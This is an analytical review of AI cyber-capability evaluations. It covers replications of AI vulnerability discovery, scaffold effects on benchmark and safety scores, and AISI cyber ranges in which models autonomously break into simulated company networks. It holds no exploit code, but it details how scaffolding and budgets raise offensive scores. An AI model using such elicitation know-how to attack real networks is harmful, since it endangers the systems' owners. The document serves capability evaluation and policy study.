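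Hundreds of candidates passed this filter. AISLE sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 in more depth with coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that appeared to be about 26 years old. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real. All of AISLE's scans and tests for the study cost less than $100 in model fees.

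This is good evidence that a cheap model can contribute to an unguided search. Nobody told the model which file to look at, every file got the same prompts, and it found flaws that nobody had reported. The prompts did contain expert knowledge, because AISLE had tuned them for memory mistakes common in C and C++. But the same prompts would work on other programs in those languages, so by METR's question this help is elicitation, not guidance.

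The final review is harder to discount. The cheap model, GPT-5.4 nano, reduced 35,000 files to a few hundred suspicions, and then people with better tools picked out the real flaws, so the model did not make the discovery end to end. A team without comparable reviewers would have had hundreds of candidates and no good way to choose among them.

Before the scan, AISLE tested the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running it three times with each of six models. The scanner detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised no false alarm on the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs, but now raised none about that flaw. GPT-5.4 detected the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep gave it the whole file with a simple prompt.

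These scores overstate the scanner's ability in several ways. The scanner counted as "quiet" if it did not report this particular flaw in the repaired file, even if it raised other false alarms. AISLE also built the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, and it tuned the prompts for the flaw's broad category. The scanner was reliable on only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort says it would probably miss most of them, along with many of AISLE's more complex finds. The published benchmark doesn't include the OpenBSD flaw.

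### How many false alarms come with one true find

A small false-alarm rate becomes a large number of false alarms when a scanner reads a whole operating system. Suppose that exactly one of 35,000 files contains a flaw, that the scanner always detects it, and that the scanner also raises a false alarm on 5% of clean files:

34,999 × 0.05 ≈ 1,750

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the person checking the reports gets one real flaw and about 1,750 false alarms. At 0.1%, the same scan produces about 35 false alarms. If each report takes an hour to check, 1,750 take roughly a year of full-time work and 35 take a week. To get from 5% to 0.1%, a filter has to remove 49 of every 50 false alarms while keeping the real flaw.

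The result also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If *k* of *N* files contain a flaw, the scanner detects a share *d* of them, and it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of clean files, then the share of reports that are true is

*kd* / (*kd* + (*N* − *k*)*f*)

With perfect detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 3% of reports are true if one file is flawed, and about 36% are true if 20 files are. A real kernel surely has more than one flaw, so the single-flaw case is pessimistic.

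AISLE's test on the repaired file is too small to show whether its scanner's false-alarm rate is nearer to 5% or 0.1%. One false alarm in 18 runs is 5.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 20%. Even 18 runs without a false alarm would prove little, because a scanner with a 5% rate has about a 40% chance of producing that result. Testers would need about 3,000 clean files without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

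The full scan is more informative. After several rounds of filtering, a few hundred candidates remained from 35,000 files, or roughly one per hundred files. AISLE reviewed only the top 30 to 40, so any real flaw further down the list was effectively missed. The useful success rate is therefore the chance that the scanner detects a flaw multiplied by the chance that it ranks a detected flaw high enough for someone to review.

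Anthropic's scaffold could avoid much of this burden because its agents could run the program. If a flaw causes a crash, a tool can confirm it, and wrong suspicions take up computing time instead of people's time. This is why Carlini and colleagues had not met a false alarm in FFmpeg. They acknowledge that they lose this near-perfect check when a flaw causes no crash.

Organisations that used Mythos Preview on their own code also reported on its false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, observed that models asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, but saw a clear improvement with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its use on curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers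 noted that four is few for software of that size, but most of the reports were still wrong because so little was left to find.

### Later replications

Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, came closest to replacing AISLE's isolated function with something a scaffold can produce. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the testers supplied the right file, but the model divided it into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent searched each one.

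Both models in Vidoc Security's test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, but GPT-5.4 never did. With Semgrep's simpler set-up, Opus 4.6 had not made either flaw its main finding in any of 16 whole-file runs. In Vidoc's test, the model divided the file without knowing where the flaw was, so the result supports the argument that scaffolds can narrow a search by themselves, at least within a file.

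Vidoc Security does not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 chunks. If 5% of chunks produced one, there would be about two per file. The cost per file stayed below $30, but at $30 a file, a sweep of the whole FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million. Anthropic's file ranking matters because of this cost, and a replication that starts from the right file does not test the ranking.

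David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, also supplied the right file and got much lower scores. They tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, running each model three times per flaw with no hints about what was wrong. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 runs, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2, an open model, in none. They call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to the older Claude Opus 4, so its score shouldn't count against Opus 4.7. No model found the OpenBSD flaw in any of the nine runs on it, where the flawed function takes up 179 of the file's 4,461 lines.

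Each agent in this study read a file and submitted one finding. Agents usually failed by settling early on a plausible suspicion elsewhere in the file. Vidoc Security made this failure less likely by sending an agent to every chunk, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the two studies, although the studies also used different models. David and Gervais note that they can't estimate a false-alarm rate because they included no clean files.

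Systematic coverage also helped in *Antaeus* (2026), which tested a scaffold that examines every function under consideration and gives the model context from the rest of the code. With both Claude and GPT models, the scaffold found more flaws than the same models did when they saw functions in isolation or explored the code freely as agents. On average, it found a confirmed flaw again in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with under 60% for the agents. It raised more false alarms than the agents, which read only part of the code.

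SRLabs, a security consultancy, saw a similar effect on a smaller scale with Gemma 4, a small open model. The model gave incomplete results from one broad prompt but useful findings from six narrow tasks that named the files to look at. Another model could write such task lists from the file names alone. Instructions that look like expert guidance may therefore not need an expert, and testers should check where the instructions came from before they discount the score.

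### Whether the system matters more than the model

These replications support part of AISLE's claim. The same models did far better when a scaffold divided up the file, and cheap models that read an entire kernel found real flaws in it. An evaluator who gives a model a whole file and a one-line prompt may badly understate what a competent team could do with that model.

The model still matters when the scaffold stays the same. In Vidoc Security's test, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time and GPT-5.4 never did. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. This comparison comes from Anthropic and measures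 crashes rather than confirmed security flaws, but the scaffold can't explain the difference if it was the same for both models.

Fort argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will beat one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. That works for flaws an adequate model can recognise, such as the one in FreeBSD. If a model reads the OpenBSD function and concludes it is secure, more copies will mostly repeat the mistake and add false alarms.

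None of the replications that began from Anthropic's published flaws ran Mythos Preview, so they can't show how much better or worse it would have done in the same scaffold. David and Gervais suggest the missing test, in which evaluators rank all the files in a project, search them in order, include clean code, fix the stopping rule in advance, and report false alarms along with finds. Running Mythos Preview and a cheap model through that test on equal budgets would do much to settle the dispute.

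In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos Preview can find complex flaws, but that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. AISLE had not asked its models to build a working attack, and Fort accepts that this step may depend more on the strongest models, so the two companies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

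In the trials behind Anthropic's main figure for attacks, the models also started from crashes that someone had already found. Mythos Preview turned these Firefox crashes into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, and Opus 4.6 did so in two. Help Net Security points out this limit, and adds that the test removed some of Firefox's defences and that Anthropic designed and ran it. The figure is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at building attacks, but it doesn't show how well either model finds flaws.

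Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Companies with access to the model reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the extra spending may explain part of the increase. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. If so, a test that counts only true finds will miss most of that advantage.

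Testers with direct access were somewhat more positive about discovery. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, written for the security company XBOW, Ziegler (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was substantially better than earlier models at finding candidate flaws, especially when it had the source code. XBOW was less impressed with how the model validated attacks. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), companies that tried such models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. This further supports the importance of the system around the model, if people count as part of that system.

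Every company in the dispute reached a conclusion that suits what it sells. Anthropic sells access to models and said that its model was exceptional. AISLE and Vidoc Security sell systems built around models and found that the system was what mattered. Semgrep sells code scanners and recommended using one to choose what the model reads. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to limit access. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Because of these interests, readers should trust the run-by-run results more than the headlines. AISLE and Semgrep both published enough detail for outsiders to check their claims, and in both cases the detail weakens the headline.

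By August, newer models had overtaken Mythos Preview on at least one kind of search. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tests whether models can find flaws that let one user reach another user's data and usually cause no crash. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, and 80% of its reports were true. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, with 76.5% of its reports true. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most accurate reports, at 88.9%, but found only 6.7% of the flaws. Semgrep's figures are more useful than a count of rediscovered flaws because they include both misses and false alarms. However, the 80% applies only to code where such flaws are about as common as in Semgrep's test set. Where they are much rarer, a larger share of Mythos's reports would be false.

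## Comparisons of one model in different scaffolds

Testers who tried to replicate Anthropic's findings usually changed the model, the scaffold and the amount of searching together, so their results could not show how much the scaffold matters. A cleaner test runs the same model on the same tasks, changes only the scaffold, and measures the change in score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects gaps of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model, whereas Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the scaffold often affects the score no more than rerunning the same one. The findings differ partly because the studies held different things constant.

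### What has to stay the same

Two scaffolds usually differ in several ways at once, such as their tools, memory, planning, checking, and limits on attempts and tokens. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model version, context window, deadline and random seeds fixed. It treats prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying or stopping as part of the scaffold.

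The budget needs particular care because a scaffold can raise a score just by using more compute. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, a scaffold that only retries, up to five attempts in total, would solve it 83% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and the scaffold can recognise success.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the two effects by running the old scaffold again with the new one's computing budget. If *S* is the score, the total gain splits into two parts:

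*S*(new) − *S*(old) = [*S*(old, new budget) − *S*(old)] + [*S*(new) − *S*(old, new budget)]

The gain from a new scaffold can be split into the gain from extra computing and the gain from better design. Suppose the old scaffold scores 40%, or 50% when given as much computing as the new one, and the new scaffold scores 55%. Then ten of the 15 points came from extra computing and five from better design.

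How much a bigger budget helps depends on the task. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that train other models. An "experience-driven" version of the agent used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic version. Each extra point took an average of 3.7 million tokens when the agent was improving a model at simple maths, and 0.9 million when it was improving one at short programming problems. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, using about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could be luck. The agent used those tokens to refine its initial strategy when it needed a different one. Removing the cost limit had helped Claude Opus 4.6 far more on CyberGym-E2E, where the extra money paid for more searching. A comparison of scaffolds at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

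Luck also inflates the differences measured between scaffolds. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged set-up in which scores differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study that runs five equally good scaffolds once each will, on average, find a gap of about 3.5 points between the best and worst.

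### Three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with predictions registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions that a general assistant might get, and answering them requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times in each scaffold. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning and scored the answers with GAIA's own program. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without an error.

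In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop. In "planner-actor-rater", the same model plays three roles, writing a plan, carrying it out, and then accepting the answer or sending it back. In "planner-then-executor", the model writes a full plan without any tools, and a fresh copy carries it out.

The table gives accuracy on Level 2, leaving out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

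| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The ranking changed with the scaffold, and GPT-5.5, Opus and Gemini each came first in one. Opus scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. Extra tool calls and text are an unlikely explanation, because ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with nine and six for the other two scaffolds. ReAct also produced more text.

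Opus's 28-point gap depends on how the faulty runs are counted. If they count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% with planner-actor-rater, which puts it behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini and halves its gap to 14 points. The fair figure is probably somewhere in between, because the fault was unrelated to the model's ability but mostly affected runs with a long history, which probably involved harder questions.

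The tools also differed. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's large gain could therefore come from the tools. Its scores differ by only about one point between the two scaffolds with identical tools.

The Haiku and Gemini results are better evidence. With the same tools, Haiku scored 26 points lower with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Switching scaffolds also moves Gemini into first place however the faulty runs are counted, though its lead is only about four points. GPT-5.5's 6-point spread is compatible with no effect.

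Starace compares these results with Pimpale and colleagues' earlier measurement of the elicitation gap, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Any such figure is a minimum, because someone else may build a better scaffold than the testers did.

### Four scaffolds on Cybench

The earlier comparison in security also found that the effect of the scaffold depended on the model. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in four scaffolds with equal limits on steps and tokens, and kept the best of three attempts. In the standard scaffold, the model writes down its reflections, plan and thoughts before each command. Of the other three, one removed these notes, one added an interactive terminal that stays open between commands, and one added web search.

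| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | GPT-4o, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Commands only | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Interactive terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Without guidance, the models tied in the standard scaffold, but with the interactive terminal, Claude solved eight tasks and GPT-4o solved four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terminal gives a model more options but is more complicated to use, so it helps only a model that can manage it. These differences are a few tasks out of 40, so they are weak evidence about either model.

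Guidance and scaffolding also seem to reinforce each other. With both the terminal and the guiding questions, Claude solved a task that had taken the first human team more than two hours. With the terminal but no questions, it solved no task that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. With the questions in the other scaffolds, it solved none that had taken longer than 52 minutes. A tester who tries each kind of help only separately would miss such a result.

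### Finished products against a rerun

Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that programmers use every day: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They ran seven models in all three scaffolds and repeated at least one set-up per model, unchanged, to measure how much the results varied by chance.

None of the three scaffolds was best overall. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each had the top score with at least one model. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of 12 comparisons.

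There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This gap coincided with answers that hit a length limit, because OpenCode does not let the model continue from where it stopped. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much.

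Other broad comparisons also found that the model matters more than the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that scores vary about five times as much across eight models as across four scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research tasks and found the same ranking in all three scaffold settings. The scaffold mainly affected how consistent a model was from run to run.

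These findings can be reconciled with Starace's. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are finished products, and each lets a model run commands and test its own work. Starace compared simpler designs, one of which had different tools. Large gaps may mostly appear when one scaffold lacks something the model needs. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% through a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% through a complete one. That 54-point gap comes from the connection, so it is little evidence about the scaffold's design. At least on routine software repair, the choice among good general-purpose scaffolds may therefore affect scores less than the biggest published gaps suggest.

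### A scaffold built for one kind of task

A scaffold designed for a particular job can still improve scores. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents write complete software projects. They added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, then combined them into a scaffold called NanoHarness. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2, most of the gain that a full commercial-style product would have produced. If ProgramBench is about as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, gains of this size on 200 tasks could be partly luck, although both models improved.

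The most reliable gains came from separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, and from specialised helpers. These helpers are copies of the model with narrow jobs, such as studying how a program should behave or comparing its output with the expected output. General helpers, with jobs like "architecture design", sometimes lowered the score, as did software that compressed the model's history.

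The useful helpers contain knowledge about how to do this kind of task. Like AISLE's scanner prompts, they count as elicitation by METR's question, but the gain from them may not carry over to other kinds of work. A developer or attacker who cares about one job can build a scaffold for it, so tests with a general-purpose scaffold may understate what they could achieve.

Adding a component to a scaffold can also change which model scores higher. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, adding one search helper reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

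### Expressing a gain as training compute

A gain of 10 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold or other technique.

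One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible solutions, tests them and learns from its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3.5:

*C′*/*C* > 10

The gain is more than 10 because GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4, and matching it would have taken an even larger model. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem, while GPT-4 got no such increase. The comparison shows that running a model for longer can replace some training, but it doesn't show that LATS is a better use of compute than giving the plain model more attempts.

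Most of the reviewed techniques had a gain above 5, but the gain depends heavily on the task. LATS had a gain of about 400 on a question-answering benchmark, though that estimate is based on only two data points. The measure is also meaningless for tasks the model can't do at all without a scaffold, such as operating laboratory equipment, and these are the tasks where a scaffold matters most.

The gain also depends on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues found that asking newer models to reason step by step helped less than it had helped older ones. Later researchers included this dependence in their measures, but for training methods rather than scaffolds. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help only with large amounts of compute from those that help at any scale. It describes its estimates as rough, partly because developers publish so little about training.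 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the gain were a fixed number, a method that works better at larger scales would seem to improve every year because developers train larger models. For the same reason, the factor of 10 for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of how much LATS would add to a current model.

### Scaffolds and measured safety

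Scaffolds can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks, which test for social bias, false beliefs, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct; a multi-agent design, in which a critic reviews the answer; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate model call and combines the results.

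Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce also changed the questions, which may explain some of its lower rate. Most questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a question up. The separate model calls then answered an open question, and a final call used their replies to pick an option.

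Gringras tested the effect of format by giving five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open form. In the open form, scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program checked the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

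A more direct test put the missing options back into map-reduce. Five models each answered 200 questions. Direct answers were safe or correct 854 times out of 1,000, compared with 681 for map-reduce and 784 for map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options thus recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The remaining 40% may come from splitting up the questions or from other differences in the prompts.

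Some effects occurred even when no options were missing. In the multi-agent scaffold, the critic saw the whole question and was instructed to look for bias, yet accuracy on bias questions whose text contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 2 and 22 points, and made them more likely to say the answer couldn't be determined. The multi-agent scaffold's average effect was less than one point, which obscures the drop on bias questions. Averages across models are just as misleading, because with map-reduce Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse on sycophancy while Llama 4 became 18.8 points better.

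These benchmarks all consist of questions, so they don't show what an agent would do with access to real email or files. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about a short description of a situation may not predict its behaviour inside a scaffold. An agent gets long, messy inputs, must work out which facts matter, and can choose from many actions instead of two or three options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. If they are right, the small average effects of ReAct and the critic offer little reassurance about agents.

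### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Several comparisons suggest that better models depend less on the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's software repair scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range from 73.2% to 77.6%. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where a more complex scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with a stronger model. On Starace's Level 1 questions, the spread fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

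This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that solves most tasks in any scaffold has little room to improve with a better one. On harder tasks, which leave more room, the pattern often disappears. On Level 2, the spreads for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 26, 22 and 28 points, though the caveats about faulty runs and different tools apply here too. Hu and colleagues found that on open-ended projects, complex scaffolds could help strong models more than weak ones, because weak models could not use the extra components.

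*Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds in how often they scored at least 0.8 on a task (a correlation of −0.73), but average score had almost no relationship with how much their rate of full credit varied (+0.16). A strong model may be able to complete most of a task in any scaffold but still need a good scaffold to complete all of it.

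Both patterns have a plausible explanation. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), as models improve, they absorb the simpler parts of a scaffold, such as step-by-step instructions, and make more ambitious scaffolds possible. Some parts are harder to absorb, such as the software needed to manage the history of any task longer than the model's context window. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce the results of a scaffolded model without the scaffold. Models of the same size always fell short, but larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap.

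The effect of scaffolding probably shrinks on any fixed set of tasks as models get stronger, but it reappears on tasks at the limit of what a model can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly concern tasks at that limit, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation.

### What published papers disclose

Readers can allow for the scaffold only if the paper describes it. Gringras and Salahshoor studied how often academic papers give such details. They searched a database of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and, from 112,303 candidates, identified 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Among the papers available in full text, 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on, and only 18.4% of all papers gave the date of the evaluation. The date matters because companies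 often update a model without changing its name. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no evaluation date, so they had to estimate it. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The papers that state a date may be more careful, or the estimated dates may be too late. Either way, the evidence for poor disclosure is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the lag.

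The index ranks models, so it doesn't capture the further loss from a weak prompt or scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would report these settings. Liu and Han would add a rerun of the same set-up, because without one, readers can't tell whether a better score came from the scaffold or from luck.

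## Simulated networks in which the model gets only a goal

Most of the tests so far end once an agent has found, exploited or repaired one flaw. An attack on a company takes many such steps across many machines. Evaluators study these attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. In the ranges described here, the model gets a goal but no hints, so the runs are unguided. The designers can still help the model by planting a route for it to find or by starting it inside the network.

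### What a range adds to single tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs both kinds of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even expert-level competition puzzles test skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines. In a simulated network, an agent has to decide what to try first, use what it learns on one machine to reach the next, and notice when something goes wrong. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix their own errors.

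Recovery from errors matters more than it might seem. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If a single failure ends the run, the agent completes the attack in about 3% of runs:

0.9^32 ≈ 0.03

If the agent instead notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its chance at each step rises to 99%, and it completes the attack in about 72% of runs:

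0.99^32 ≈ 0.72

A test of single steps would give both agents the same 90%.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The designers planted a 32-step route to this goal, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the scaffold as a standard ReAct agent with common security tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

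In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18. That is slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it completed.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacks on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

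In a range, an agent that fails at an early step never gets to attempt the later ones. AISI explains that the earlier version of the model got stuck on Cooling Tower in the parts of the network with ordinary office computers, so the test gave little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. To test the later steps, evaluators have to help the agent past the step it failed, as Cybench does with its guiding questions, or start it further along.

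The token budget also held the scores down. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

### How a planted route helps

The designers don't tell the agent which route they planted, but planting one guarantees that a solution exists, just as every program in CyberGym has a flaw. They also have to check that the route works, so they tend to choose weaknesses that people already know how to exploit and make sure each one leads to the next. In a real network, an agent can find several weaknesses and still not reach its goal because they don't connect.

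To see how much this guarantee could matter, suppose an agent completes 60% of its runs in a range with a planted route, but only a quarter of similar real networks have a route that it could follow. If it does equally well on those, its success rate across all the real networks is

0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

or 15%. The range measures the 60% and gives no information about the quarter. For badly maintained networks, the share with a usable route may be close to 100%, and then the planted route adds little that an attacker would not have anyway. For well-maintained networks, it could be most of the difficulty.

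Testers can divide a planted route into steps in advance and give partial credit. Failure is also easier to interpret when a range has a planted route, because the model, its scaffold or its budget was inadequate, whereas a range without one may have contained nothing to find.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range tests whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise". The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.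 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents were given only this objective. This setup is close to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers novel attacks by a model "given only a high level desired goal".

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
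| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate in this network, because a result that good would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were below about 78%.

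*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also criticises coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range, because AISI spent those months building the network, not attacking it. AISI gave a human time for The Last Ones, but there is no comparable figure for how long experts would need to break into Zero Energy. AISI calls the new range significantly harder but can't say by how much.

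The two Astra models' success shows that a route to the goal existed, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure can't be explained by an impossible task. Sol may still have failed because of poor elicitation, since AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

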